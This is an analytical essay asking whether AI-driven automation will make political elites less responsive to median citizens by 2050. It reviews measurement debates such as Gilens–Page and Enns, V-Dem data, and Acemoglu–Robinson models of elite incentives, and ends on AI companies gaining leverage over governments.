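# Will AI-enabled automation make political elites less responsive to median citizens by 2050?

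## What exactly is the prediction, and what would count as its coming true?

In a democracy, citizens are supposed to have some say in what their government does. Political scientists have spent decades trying to work out how much say they have, usually by comparing opinion surveys with laws, or legislators' votes with the wishes of their districts. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises a new question, which is whether the people who run governments will still have reason to care what ordinary citizens want if machines come to do most of the work that people now do for pay.

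Pessimists expect political elites to have less reason to respond to median citizens. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states have served their populations tolerably well largely because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A state that can tax AI profits and staff its police and offices with machines needs its people much less, and elections alone may not be enough to keep it serving them. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raises the same worry in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He fears that the implicit bargain behind democracy may fail if citizens lose their economic leverage, which is the power they have over elites because elites lose something when citizens stop working, paying taxes or serving.

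Optimists expect politicians to become more responsive. The Stanford political economist Andrew Hall (2026), in *Building Political Superintelligence*, compares AI with the printing press: printing made information widely available, while AI can also find, analyse and explain it. Better-informed voters are harder to ignore, and an automated delegate could watch the city council for a citizen who has no time to. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, goes further and describes personal AI systems that would learn a citizen's views and help decide hundreds of ballot questions. Both pieces attach conditions. Hall, for example, points out that AI companies, rather than voters, control the agents people use today.

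These expectations could both be right about the forces at work, and the outcome would then depend on which force is stronger.

### The terms

Political elites are the people who make or directly steer government decisions: elected politicians, senior officials, and the donors and business leaders with regular access to them. The median citizen is the adult whose view on a given policy question falls in the middle. If all adults were lined up by the minimum wage they favour, for example, the median citizen would be the one halfway along. Some studies instead define the median citizen as the person in the middle of the income distribution, whose views may be quite different from the median view on a given question.

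AI-enabled automation means the use of AI and AI-controlled machines to do work that people have done for pay, including the work of officials, police and soldiers. This is narrower than "AI". *Of the People, By the Algorithm* (Rymon 2025) follows international bodies in defining AI as any machine-based system that produces predictions, recommendations, content or decisions, which includes the algorithms that rank social media posts. If those algorithms made voters angrier and politicians less attentive, the cause would be AI but not the automation of work.

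That leaves the pair of words that cause most of the trouble. Congruence is how closely policy matches what citizens want at one moment, whatever the cause. Responsiveness is how far policy changes when citizens' preferences change or differ. Louwerse and Andeweg (2020) accordingly treat congruence as static and responsiveness as a process. Researchers usually estimate responsiveness with an equation that Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, sets out:

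Policy = α + β × Preferences + e

Here β measures responsiveness. If it is zero, policy is unrelated to what people want. The constant α is any lasting bias towards more or less policy than the public prefers, and e is everything else that affects policy.

Matsusaka (2025), in *“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation*, uses an example to show that policy can match public opinion (congruence) without following changes in it (responsiveness), and the reverse. Suppose the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, then change their minds and want $11. If the government does nothing, policy now matches opinion, but the government hasn't responded to the change. If it had responded by adding a dollar, it would have been perfectly responsive, but the resulting $12 wage would have been further from what citizens want. Matsusaka also compared the two measures using 4,192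 votes by American state legislators on 33 laws that voters later judged in referendums. The measures did not reliably agree, and the more responsive group of legislators was sometimes the less congruent one.

Forecasters should worry that policy can match what median citizens want even when politicians don't respond to them. Larry Bartels (2023), in *Measuring Political Inequality*, reviews studies from several countries and finds large inequalities in influence alongside more modest inequalities in congruence, which some scholars call "democracy by coincidence". When the middle and the affluent want the same thing, policy will suit the middle even if politicians listen only to the affluent. Enns (2015) starts from this possibility in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*. The two groups mostly do want the same thing. In one large American dataset, support for proposed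 policies among people at the 50th and 90th income percentiles correlates at 0.94. Automation could therefore strip the median citizen of influence and still leave policy roughly where that citizen wants it, perhaps for years. The loss would become visible only when interests diverged, for instance over how heavily to tax the owners of the machines.

The prediction concerns citizens' power, so a match between legislators' votes and what citizens want is poor evidence if legislators would have voted the same way regardless. Matsusaka would object to putting so much weight on responsiveness if it does not track that match. His objection is a fair challenge to anyone who wants to grade a democracy, but that is a different purpose from measuring power.

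### Three claims that people run together

People discussing AI and democracy tend to confuse three claims: that responsiveness will fall by 2050, that AI-enabled automation will cause the fall, and, boldest of all, that democracy will end.

Responsiveness can fall without AI. Democratic backsliding, a decline in the democratic quality of a country's institutions whether or not elections continue, was well under way before AI had replaced many workers anywhere. Von Knebel, who considers automation a grave threat to democracy, begins *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) with a count of 42 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2023. If citizens of those countries have less influence in 2050, the cause may be something other than AI, such as a president packing the courts in the 2020s.

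Automation can lower responsiveness without ending democracy. In the milder scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, elections continue and politicians still formally make the decisions, but they rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass and how to draft them. Citizens find the resulting laws hard to follow, and protest loses its force because the state no longer depends on their cooperation. Most definitions would still class such a country as a democracy. Von Knebel makes the much stronger claim that dictatorships could gradually or suddenly replace democracies. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho 2025) treats the breakdown of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely outcome with very bad consequences. Even if democracy ended, some responsiveness could remain, since authoritarian governments, as Enns notes, take some account of public opinion.

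The prediction that automation will make elites less responsive is a causal claim. It requires that responsiveness fall and that automation be a main cause, so it cannot be more probable than the fall alone. Someone who thinks a fall is 70 percent likely, and that automation would be a main cause in half of those cases, should give the prediction a 35 percent chance. A good argument that elections will survive does little to settle whether the prediction is true.

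### The choices that decide the answer

The result can depend on which countries the prediction covers and how they are weighted. Carles Boix's *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021) suggests that growth, and governments able to respond, may soften the effects of AI in advanced democracies, so Denmark and the world need separate forecasts. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) averages expert ratings of democracy in several ways. Liberal democracy is down 10 percent from a 2012 peak if every country counts equally, and more than 36 percent from a 2000 peak if countries are weighted by the size of their economies. A sensible rule would fix the list of countries at the start. If it covered only countries that were still democracies in 2050, it would leave out the worst cases and the average would look healthier.

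The baseline year can also affect the result. Nord and colleagues record a sharp drop for the United States in 2025, so a forecast measured from that year starts at a low point, with less room for a further fall and more for a recovery. An average over several years is a safer baseline than 2025 alone.

The prediction also needs a minimum size for the fall in responsiveness, because small changes can't be distinguished from measurement error. V-Dem's simple country average peaked in 2012, but the decline from that peak became statistically significant only in 2020. Estimates of responsiveness rest on far fewer observations than V-Dem's ratings, so if any fall counted, whether the prediction came true would depend partly on noise.

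The hardest choice is what to compare responsiveness in 2050 with. Scudder and Grillos, writing in the *Journal of Public Policy* in 2026, reject both zero responsiveness and a perfect match as yardsticks, and recommend comparing across periods, countries and issues. But to attribute a change to automation, one needs a comparison with a 2050 in which automation did not happen, and nobody will observe that. A simple before-and-after comparison can therefore give the wrong answer. If responsiveness in 2050 is the same as today, automation may still have lowered it while better-informed voters raised it by the same amount. If responsiveness has fallen by a fifth, but democratic backsliding without automation would have cut it by a third, then automation made the fall smaller.

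Comparing countries would help somewhat in judging whether automation had caused a fall in responsiveness. If responsiveness fell most where machines had replaced the most workers, and fell after they had replaced them, automation would be a more likely cause. This evidence would still be weak, because governments that already ignore their citizens may be the keenest to automate their police, so low responsiveness could lead to automation. AI will also probably reach every country to some degree, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Bartels describes similar difficulties in ordinary studies of influence. Public opinion can be a result of policy as well as a cause, and a foreign threat can increase both public support for defence spending and the defence budget, even if neither affects the other. The most workable approach is probably to forecast the fall in responsiveness by itself,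 under a fixed rule, and to state separately how much of it one would expect automation to explain.

### Three possible rules

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast came true. Without them a forecaster can read almost any state of the world in 2050 as confirmation, which is the usual trouble with vaguely worded forecasts. The three rules below are samples, and someone could defend other thresholds. A repeated study of opinion and policy might work like this:

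The forecast comes true if the estimated effect of median-income citizens' support on a policy proposal's chance of adoption is at least a quarter lower for proposals that pollsters asked about in 2037–2046 than for those they asked about in 2015–2024, and the 95 percent confidence interval for the change excludes zero. Researchers must make both estimates with the same method, published before 2030, and in the same ten or more countries, all of them democracies in 2025.

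The rule follows a study by the American political scientist Martin Gilens, who estimated support for 1,779 proposed policies at three points in the income distribution and checked whether each became law within four years. Because of that four-year wait, the later period has to stop in 2046. The rule also fixes the method in advance, since two competent teams could otherwise settle the same forecast in opposite ways. Enns reanalysed Gilens's data and showed that the common practice of looking only at proposals on which income groups disagree can itself make influence look unequal. The rule would miss anything that pollsters never ask about, including proposals that elites have kept off the agenda. It also could not show where the lost influence had gone, since Gilens's "affluent" Americans, at the 90th percentile, had family incomes of just over $155,000 in 2022 terms and cannot represent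 the owners of AI companies.

An expert rating would be much easier to look up:

The forecast comes true if the population-weighted average of V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, across the countries that were democracies in 2025, falls by at least 0.10 from 2025 to 2050. Both years' figures come from the edition that covers 2050.

The index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections, civil liberties, checks on the executive and the rule of law. None of these measures how closely policy matches public opinion, so the hollowed-out democracy that Kulveit and colleagues fear might score quite well. A government that weakened the courts to pass a policy most people wanted would score lower, even though it was closely following the median citizen.

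The last option is to ask citizens themselves:

The forecast is about the share of adults who say that people like them have some influence on what the government does. It comes true if that share falls by at least ten percentage points between 2025 and 2050 in at least two thirds of the countries where the same survey question ran in both years.

People's sense of their influence is worth knowing, but it can change when their actual influence doesn't. Scudder and Grillos cite experimental evidence that Americans respond as favourably to being heard by their representatives as to getting the policy they want. A government whose AI systems answered every complaint promptly and kindly might raise the survey figure without changing any decisions. Citizens can also lose faith in politicians who follow the polls as closely as before.

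Of these measures, the study of opinion and policy comes closest to the definition of responsiveness, but it is the least likely to exist in 2050 because someone has to pay for it and repeat it using the same methods. V-Dem's index is the most likely to still be published, though it is the furthest from that definition. It would make sense to give a separate probability for each measure.

### Whether the measures will last

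A rule written in 2026 has to work for 24 years, which is a long time for a research project. V-Dem's report reached only its tenth edition in 2026. V-Dem also recalculates its scores for all past years with each new edition, so the 2025 score published today may differ from the 2025 score in the 2051 tables. The sample rule therefore takes both scores from one edition.

The meaning of a measure can change over time even if its name doesn't. Bartels doubts that one person's "7" on a ten-point left-right scale means the same as another's, or as an expert's, especially when new issues are changing what left and right stand for. AI may add to the problem. Rymon expects elected representatives to become designers of automated decision systems, who settle contested ideas such as fairness by choosing technical parameters. If much of policy is set through those parameters, a count of proposals that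 became law will miss it. And if citizens let AI proxies answer pollsters for them, the preferences recorded in 2050 will partly be a model's estimates of what those citizens want.

A careful forecaster would archive the question wordings and the code, name a replacement for each measure, and appoint a panel to rule on unforeseen cases. The scoring rule also has to cover the case in which no usable measure survives. Scoring the forecast as false would then be a mistake, because a government that had stopped caring what its citizens think might well stop funding surveys of their opinions.

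## How much do politicians follow the median citizen today?

Political scientists disagree about how much politicians follow the median citizen today, so forecasts of a decline have no agreed starting level. Most of this research defines the median citizen by income. The best-known estimate, for the United States, is that people in the middle have roughly zero influence, but critics argue that the same data cannot show whether politicians ignore them.

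### The near-zero estimate

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), reused Gilens's 1,779 proposals, which come from national surveys about federal policy between 1981 and 2002. What was new in 2014 was a single regression with three rival influences in it: support at the 50th income percentile, support at the 90th (the "affluent"), and the positions of powerful interest groups, from defence contractors to labour unions. They scored the groups' position on each proposal like this:

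Net alignment = ln(F + ½f + 1) − ln(O + ½o + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour, f is the number somewhat in favour, O is the number strongly opposed, and o is the number somewhat opposed. The logarithms make each additional group on a side count for less than the one before.

| Influence on policy | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient with all three together |
|---|---|---|
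| Middle-income opinion | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent opinion | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

All three scales run from 0 to 1, and the standard errors are 0.08 or 0.09. Tested alone, middle-income opinion predicts policy quite well. Its coefficient falls sharply once the other two are included, which Gilens and Page take to mean that middle-income citizens get the policies they want mainly when more powerful people want the same thing. If affluent support rises from one in five to four in five, with the other influences held neutral, the estimated chance of adoption rises from about 18 percent to about 45 percent. A similar rise in middle-income support leaves the chance near 30 percent.

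Interest groups do not make up for this. The correlation between their net position and middle-income opinion is only 0.04. Business groups also have more total influence than unions and membership organisations, mostly because about twice as many business groups take a side on the average issue.

Together, the three influences explain only about 7 percent of the variation in which proposals succeeded. Federal policy is also hard for anyone to change. Even proposals that 80 percent of the public supported were adopted only about 43 percent of the time.

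### Why critics distrust it

Middle-income and affluent citizens agree so often that the regression can't easily separate their influence on policy. Gilens and Page treated part of the agreement as survey error common to both measures and corrected for it, which lowered the correlation between the two groups' preferences from 0.94 to 0.78. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), find it unclear how much of the agreement was error and how much was real. Enns shows that the results change with the size of the correction, and thinks this one was almost certainly too large. Bashir (2015) had already argued that Gilens and Page's model tends to underestimate the influence of middle-income citizens.

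In earlier work Gilens had tried another way round the problem. He kept only the proposals on which the affluent and the poor (the 10th percentile) differed by more than ten percentage points. Across those 723 proposals, affluent support predicted adoption, with a coefficient of 0.46, and support among the poor did not, with a coefficient of 0.02. In his May 2026 article, Enns traces this contrast to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears when someone pools them. An invented example shows how it works:

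| Who likes the proposal more | Support among the poor | Chance of adoption |
|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 40% |
| The affluent | 50% | 50% |
| The poor | 60% | 35% |
| The poor | 80% | 45% |

Within each pair, 20 points more support among the poor raises the chance of adoption by 10 points. But a researcher who fits one line through all four rows will estimate the increase at less than one point, because the proposals with the most support among the poor are mostly ones the affluent like less, and those start from a lower chance of adoption.

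Enns found the same pattern in Gilens's data. When he added a variable recording which group liked a proposal more, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent. He reports a similar result for the middle. He also simulated a country in which rich and poor had equal influence. Applied to that country, Gilens's method produced coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost the same as for the real United States.

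Enns warns against concluding that American politicians treat everyone alike. He simulated another country, where politicians listened only to the affluent, and his own corrected method still showed the poor having as much influence as the affluent. The correction can therefore miss real inequality, just as Gilens's method can find inequality where there is none. The preferences of the poor and the affluent are so similar that researchers can't tell from the data who has the influence.

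In a model that includes interest groups, Enns estimates a coefficient of 3.11 for general public opinion, 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. (The model is logistic, so these numbers are not comparable with those of Gilens and Page.) He concludes that American policy strongly reflects what the public wants. That may well be right, but it is weaker evidence that politicians follow the median citizen than it seems. The opinion of the whole public correlates at 0.95 with the opinion of the affluent, so a government that listened only to the affluent would produce a rather similar result.

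The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated…"?*, asked Enns whether the political conclusion had changed much. Proposals still pass more often when the affluent like them more than other people do, which sounds close to what Gilens had been saying. Enns answered that this isn't responsiveness and may not even be an advantage. In 1986, for example, 17 percent of the affluent and 6 percent of the poor supported cutting Medicare spending by $700 million. Most of the affluent opposed the cut, so it is hard to see how a better chance of passing it would have served them. Perhaps business lobbies or the very rich favoured such proposals and pushed them through.

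Gelman and Enns agree that influence probably climbs steeply above the 90th percentile, though Gilens's data cannot show it.

### Who wins when the middle and the affluent disagree

Branham and colleagues used simple counts instead of regressions. Majorities of middle-income and affluent people agreed on 1,594 proposals (89.6 percent). On the other 185, the affluent got their way 98 times (53 percent) and middle-income people 87 times (47 percent).

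The affluent did somewhat better than this near tie suggests, because most proposals fail and the affluent were more often the side asking for change, on 107 of the disputed proposals against 78 for the middle. If policymakers had ignored both groups and passed the same share of each group's proposals, the affluent would have won only about 47 percent of the time, rather than 50. Proposals with majority support only among the affluent passed 37 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for those with majority support only in the middle. That difference is at the edge of statistical significance.

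Of the policies that Branham and colleagues could classify, the affluent secured 15 conservative ones and 8 liberal ones against the wishes of the middle. A liberal example is wider access to the abortion pill RU-486, which the affluent wanted and the middle did not. In 22 years, the middle did not secure any conservative policy that the affluent opposed.

Enns and Gilens disagree about how much these defeats matter. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns pointed out that even where support among the middle and the affluent differs by more than ten points, it correlates at 0.68. The proposals the middle likes most are usually the ones the affluent like most, so following either group leads to similar policies. Gilens objected in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* (2015), reporting that the affluent were twice as likely as the middle to see policies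 they strongly favoured adopted. Enns replied in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that this result came from only 5.1 percent of the data. Giving the middle the same success rate would have changed about 20 outcomes between 1981 and 2004, or 1.1 percent of all proposals.

Twenty outcomes could be quite important, since the groups disagree on subjects including taxes, trade and the regulation of companies. Also, Enns's reply is about how satisfied the middle should be, not how much power it has.

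### Europe

Researchers who copied Gilens's design in northern Europe did not find that the middle has more influence there than in the United States, even though incomes are more equal, unions are stronger and the state pays for much of the cost of election campaigns. Elsässer, Hense and Schäfer studied Germany, and others studied the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden. Together the four datasets cover 1,958 proposals between 1960 and 2016. Support at the median is about half as strongly related to adoption as support among the affluent. On the 740 proposals where the middle and the affluent differ by at least ten points, the coefficient is 0.54 for the affluent and −0.09 for the middle, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

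These results use the kind of comparison that Enns criticises, so they don't independently confirm the American estimate of zero influence. Until someone reruns them with his checks, they deserve about as much doubt as that estimate. They are still some evidence against the idea that expensive campaigns are the main reason for unequal influence, because the estimated gap is just as wide in countries where campaigns are cheap.

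Comparisons between left-wing and right-wing governments are more useful, since a flaw in the method should affect both roughly equally. In Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, the affluent had a smaller advantage when left-wing parties held more cabinet posts. Norway showed the opposite pattern, though not on economic and welfare policy. Before 1998, left-wing governments in these countries were much more responsive to low- and middle-income citizens on economic and welfare questions than right-wing governments were, but the difference disappeared from 1998 onwards. Whatever the cause, responsiveness on the questions where automation would matter most seems to have declined well before AI could do many people's jobs.

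Research on taxes and benefits is more encouraging. In most of eighteen advanced democracies, middle-class incomes after taxes and benefits have kept up with economic growth since the 1970s, even though inequality in market incomes rose sharply. The United States is a partial exception. This is good evidence that democracies have not abandoned the middle class, but weaker evidence that the middle class influences policy, because governments may have had other reasons to support its incomes, such as a need for skilled workers.

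### Do unions make politicians listen?

If people owe some of their political influence to their work, organised workers should have more influence. In *Reducing Unequal Representation* (2021), Michael Becher and Daniel Stegmueller found that members of the US Congress respond more equally to poorer and richer constituents where unions are stronger. Enns cites their work as one of several studies in which the influence of income groups depends on political and local conditions.

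This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether workers' organisation matters, and the result supports the pessimists' argument. Poorer Americans can vote whether or not their local unions are strong, so if their representatives pay more attention to them where unions are strong, their influence doesn't come from the vote alone.

It is less clear how automation would change this effect. A union's threat to strike works only while employers need its members. A union can also fund candidates and bring people to the polls, even if its members are easy to replace. But if those members lose their jobs, the union will soon run short of dues, so its political influence might fade too, though more slowly.

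Some evidence also weighs against a simple link between unions and influence. Swedish unions are far stronger than American ones and have long had a formal role in making policy, yet the estimated advantage of the affluent is at least as large in Sweden as in the United States. Given the doubts about those estimates, this evidence should reduce confidence in the link but not eliminate it.

### What ratings of democracy measure

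Gilens and Page's data end in 2002, and newer ratings of democracy are much more negative. Nord and colleagues count 44 countries that were becoming more autocratic in 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The new additions include Italy and the United Kingdom. For the first time in over 50 years, they do not class the United States as a liberal democracy. Their score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in more than a century. However, their scores for American elections stayed stable.

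Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports a survey of 568 political scientists in July 2026. On average, they rated American democracy at 60 out of 100, close to their recent ratings of Mexico (60) and Poland (63) and far below Canada (88). The American rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 53 in April 2025, then partly recovered. Fifty-five percent said the country has free and fair elections but only moderate checks on those in power, while 41 percent said elections are unfair and checks are weak.

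Like V-Dem's index, these ratings don't measure how much influence citizens have. Gilens and Page found that the median citizen had almost no influence in 1981–2002, although V-Dem classed the United States as a liberal democracy throughout that period. If both are right, a country can be rated highly while its politicians ignore the median citizen. The ratings also cover shorter periods. The experts' rating fell by 14 points in five months, whereas Gilens waited four years to see whether each proposal would succeed. Nobody yet knows how the upheaval of 2025 affected responsiveness.

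Ordinary Americans' ratings are even harder to interpret because they depend heavily on party. In July 2026 Republicans rated American democracy 59 and Democrats rated it 50, compared with 64 and 45 a few months earlier.

Only 4 percent of Bright Line Watch's experts thought that the United States mostly or fully meets the standard of drawing electoral districts without favouring a party. States have also been redrawing districts mid-decade for partisan gain, although public approval of the practice fell from 30 percent in September 2025 to 20 percent in July 2026. Politicians in safe seats have less to fear from the median voter, so this evidence is a good reason to expect lower responsiveness, though it doesn't measure responsiveness itself.

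### How much is there to lose?

If Gilens and Page are right, the median American has very little influence for automation to take away. Their coefficient for that influence is 0.03, with a standard error of 0.08, so no researcher could detect a fall of a quarter. Anyone who cites their study as proof that the rich already rule should therefore consider a further measurable fall in the United States unlikely, however much they fear AI.

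Their estimate also counts against the theory that people have power because the state and employers need them. The American economy depended on its workers between 1981 and 2002, so if median citizens had no say over policy even then, being needed was not enough to give them one. A defender of the theory could answer that being needed secures more basic things, such as schools, pensions and freedom from repression, and that surveys about proposed policy changes rarely cover things nobody is proposing to take away. This seems fair, but it means that the usual studies of responsiveness would miss much of the loss that pessimists predict.

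Zero is probably too low an estimate of the median citizen's influence, though. It depends on disputed corrections, and the analysis that once seemed to support it can produce a zero even when influence is equal. The evidence fits better with middle-income citizens having some influence, though nobody can say precisely how much. They probably have less than the affluent and surely less than the very rich.

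If the influence is real, a loss would be easier to detect, though still not easy. Enns estimates a coefficient of 3.11 for the public as a whole, with a standard error of 0.40. If someone repeated the study in the 2040s with equal precision, the difference between the two estimates would have a standard error of about 0.57, so responsiveness would have to fall by more than a third before the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference excluded zero. Pooling ten countries would help detect smaller declines.

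Any estimate of what 2050 would look like without automation also has to include the decline already under way. Automation caused neither the change in Europe's left-wing governments nor the weakening of Congress in 2025, and both could continue without AI. The estimate is very uncertain for the United States. Experts in the Bright Line Watch survey expect American democracy to rate 72 in 2032 if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, and 49 if a Republican endorsed by Donald Trump wins.

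## Why might rulers need citizens less once machines do the work?

Elites created most of the world's democracies themselves, even though democracy allows poorer people to tax them. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* that elites share power when refusing would hurt them more than sharing. Pessimists about AI expect that machines will leave elites with little to lose by refusing.

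### The elite's choice

Acemoglu, an economist, and Robinson, a political scientist, imagine a country with a rich elite that governs and a poorer majority that doesn't. The majority can still strike, riot and occasionally overthrow the government. An elite that faces such a threat can share power, use force, or do nothing and put up with the trouble. In simplified form:

Elites share power if C < R and C < U

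C is what the elite loses by sharing power, mostly through higher taxes. R is what it loses by using repression, through deaths, wrecked property, foreign sanctions and the risk that repression fails. U is what it loses by leaving the unrest alone. In the book, unrest means a revolution that always succeeds and leaves the elite with nothing, so an elite facing a real threat never ignores it. Letting U vary is more realistic, since most protests fall well short of revolution.

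The elite could also try to buy off the majority. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this often fails because unrest is temporary. Strikers run out of savings, crowds go home, and soldiers give back their weapons after a war. Citizens know that an elite that promised generous benefits under pressure can cancel them a year later. The right to vote gives citizens more lasting power. It is harder to take back because people who have it form parties and unions that will fight to keep it.

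Here is an example with invented numbers, which one can read as percentages of the elite's income:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of sharing power (C) | 20 | 45 |
| Cost of repression (R) | 30 | 8 |
| Cost of unrest (U) | 35 | 5 |
| Cheapest option | Share power | Ignore the unrest |

Any one of the three changes would have been enough. If only C rose to 45, the elite would choose repression, with R still at 30. If only R fell to 8, it would also choose repression, and if only U fell to 5, it would ignore the unrest. But the changes have to be large. R could fall by almost a third, from 30 to 21, and the elite would still share power. If real elites reason at all like this, automation could advance a long way without any visible political effect, and the effect could then come quite suddenly.

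It is also worth noticing that the elite in the right-hand column doesn't bother with repression. Ignoring people is cheaper.

### What would change the costs

How much unrest hurts a government depends heavily on strikes. From December 2002, managers of Venezuela's state oil company went on strike for two months, which crippled the economy. If machines had run the wells and refineries, President Hugo Chávez could have waited for the strikers to give up. Likewise, refusing military service would not put pressure on a government that no longer wanted conscripts.

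This loss of leverage may not be steady. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate automation with a simple model in which wages rise at first, because people become more productive at the tasks machines can't yet do, and then collapse before machines can do everything. Workers doing those remaining tasks could halt a whole automated industry, so their strikes might be more powerful than today's. But the median citizen might not be among them, and a few thousand indispensable technicians could bargain for themselves and leave everyone else no better off.

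Repression has always required people willing to carry it out. In December 1989 Romania's Ceaușescu government used the army against demonstrators, and the army switched sides. Amodei points out that today's autocrats are limited by what their police and soldiers will agree to do, and that automated forces would remove this limit. Surveillance also lets a government act before a crowd forms. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese local governments bought facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the purchases helped suppress it. This is evidence that AI makes repression easier, although those governments still needed human police to make the arrests.

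Some deterrents to repression would remain. Foreign governments could impose sanctions, as they did on South Africa in the 1980s. Citizens might also get automated weapons of their own. Von Knebel considers a future in which armed drones are so widespread that governments still have to appease the public, but notes that terrorists and criminals would have the drones too.

The cost of sharing power rises because people without wages have more to gain from redistribution. Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows how. Suppose the elite makes up a fraction δ of the population and receives a share θ of all income. In a democracy the median voter, who is one of the poorer citizens, chooses a tax rate τ, and everyone receives an equal share of the revenue. Taxation also wastes some income, W(τ), and the waste grows faster as the rate goes up. Repression destroys a fraction κ of income. The elite then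 prefers repression to democracy if:

κ < [τ(θ − δ) + δW(τ)] / θ

In an invented example, the elite is 10 percent of the population and W(τ) is τ²/2. If the elite receives 40 percent of all income, the median voter chooses a tax rate of 33 percent, and the elite prefers repression to democratisation if repression costs less than 26 percent of the elite's income. If automation raises the elite's share to 80 percent, the median voter chooses a tax rate of 78 percent, and the elite prefers repression if it costs less than 72 percent of the elite's income.

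In the model, greater inequality also gives citizens more to gain from revolution, an effect pessimists mention less often. A revolution destroys a fraction μ of income and the citizens keep the rest, so their share of the original total goes from 1 − θ to 1 − μ. Revolution makes them better off whenever θ is greater than μ. Acemoglu and Robinson conclude that democracy is most likely at middling levels of inequality, where citizens are discontented enough to threaten revolt but elites don't have so much to lose that they would rather fight. The pessimistic argument therefore depends on automated police and soldiers making revolt very unlikely to succeed, as well as on rising inequality.

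Growth could instead lower the cost of concessions. Amodei thinks AI might allow economies to grow by 10 to 20 percent a year, which would make them ten times larger in roughly 13 to 24 years. In an economy that size, giving everyone today's average income would take only a tenth of total output, and elites might agree to that out of mild goodwill. But recipients would have no way to make elites keep paying, so the problem of broken promises would remain. Policy could then be congruent with what citizens want even though elites were not responding to them.

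### Was the industrial age an exception?

The same trade-off can explain why democracy spread when it did. In farming societies, elites mostly owned land. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners have more to fear from democracy than factory owners do, because land is easier to tax. Land is also easy to divide among the poor, whereas a factory is useless once it is broken up. Landowners have less to fear from turmoil, they argue, because factories depend on the cooperation of workers and trading partners. Industrialisation therefore gave elites less to lose by sharing power, and it gave employers a reason to want tax-funded schools. It also made refusing to share power more dangerous, because it brought people together in cities where they could organise.

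Some pessimists therefore see democracy as flourishing in a limited period between industrialisation and widespread automation. After that, elites would again live off assets that need little cooperation from anyone. Ordinary people would again have strong reasons to demand a large share of those assets, and schooling them would no longer raise profits. But companies can build their next data centres abroad, while landowners could not move their land. Owners who can leave have less to fear from taxes at home, so they may have less reason than the old landed aristocracies to resist democracy.

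### Countries that are already democracies

Acemoglu and Robinson's elites are deciding whether to grant democracy. In many countries citizens already have it, and the book gives reasons why it tends to last. Parties and unions defend democracy because they would lose what they have built if it fell, and the majority may have more control over the army than before. We can add this to the comparison as D, the cost to the elite of getting round democratic institutions. With the invented figures for the automated economy, ignoring citizens saves the elite 40, so institutions protect citizens only if D is more than 40. *A Theory of Political Transitions*, a 2001 article by Acemoglu and Robinson, gives some theoretical reason to worry that this protection could fail. In its model, highly unequal societies are less likely to keep democracy once they have it, because redistribution gives the rich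 a motive for a coup.

A larger gap in the argument is that the elite in the model is simply the rich, who pay the taxes. Elected politicians are political elites too, but redistribution costs most of them very little and can win them votes. A politician whose voters have lost their wages has a strong reason to promise them a share of the machines' profits. To conclude that politicians will become less responsive, pessimists must show either that the state will have less reason to look after its people or that the owners of AI will have more influence over politicians than voters do.

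Kulveit and colleagues make this case by looking at three things the state now gets from people, one of which is tax revenue. A government funded by taxes on people's work gains when they are healthy, educated and free to start businesses. If its revenue came from AI profits instead, it would lose little by letting schools decline. The usual comparison is with oil states, which already get part of their revenue from a source other than their citizens' work.

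Rulers also need people to serve in the security forces. Governments can't safely mistreat the groups from which they recruit soldiers and police, and individual officers can refuse orders. Automation weakens both checks. Finally, rulers rely on officials and judges to apply the law, and these people can use their own judgment to soften a harsh rule or question a strange one. If AI systems drafted, interpreted and enforced most laws, fewer people could do so.

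These changes could happen at different times. Kulveit and colleagues note that wages have made up around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century. The tax argument therefore applies only after an enormous economic change. But police and soldiers are a small part of the workforce, so a government could automate much of its coercive power while most citizens still had jobs and paid taxes. Repression would then become easier long before strikes became less damaging.

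Governments would have ordinary reasons to automate. Rival states may be automating their armies, AI may cost less than civil servants, and AI systems that stay under control don't take bribes or build up rival centres of power. Redistribution might even weaken citizens in one respect. Kulveit and colleagues argue that if people lived mainly on state payments, they would lose their economic leverage over the government and it would gain leverage over them. Pensioners are a partial counterexample, since they depend on the state and politicians still court them, but other people's work pays for their pensions.

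### The hold of AI's owners on politicians

Carvalho describes how the owners of AI could gain power over governments. In this scenario, competition with China leads the American government to exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help finance them, and protect their secrets. Cheaper capital and lighter regulation help the AI companies buy power plants, chip makers and other businesses. Companies that have dismissed their staff and rebuilt their operations around AI can't easily go back, so their AI suppliers can raise prices and take most of the profit. The AI companies end up drawing in a large part of the world economy, which Carvalho calls an "AI black hole".

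These companies then gain political power because the government depends on them for revenue. Income tax receipts fall just as millions of people need support, so the government has to get the money from the AI companies, which bargain for a say in how the government spends it. The companies can also punish opponents by denying them access to the best models.

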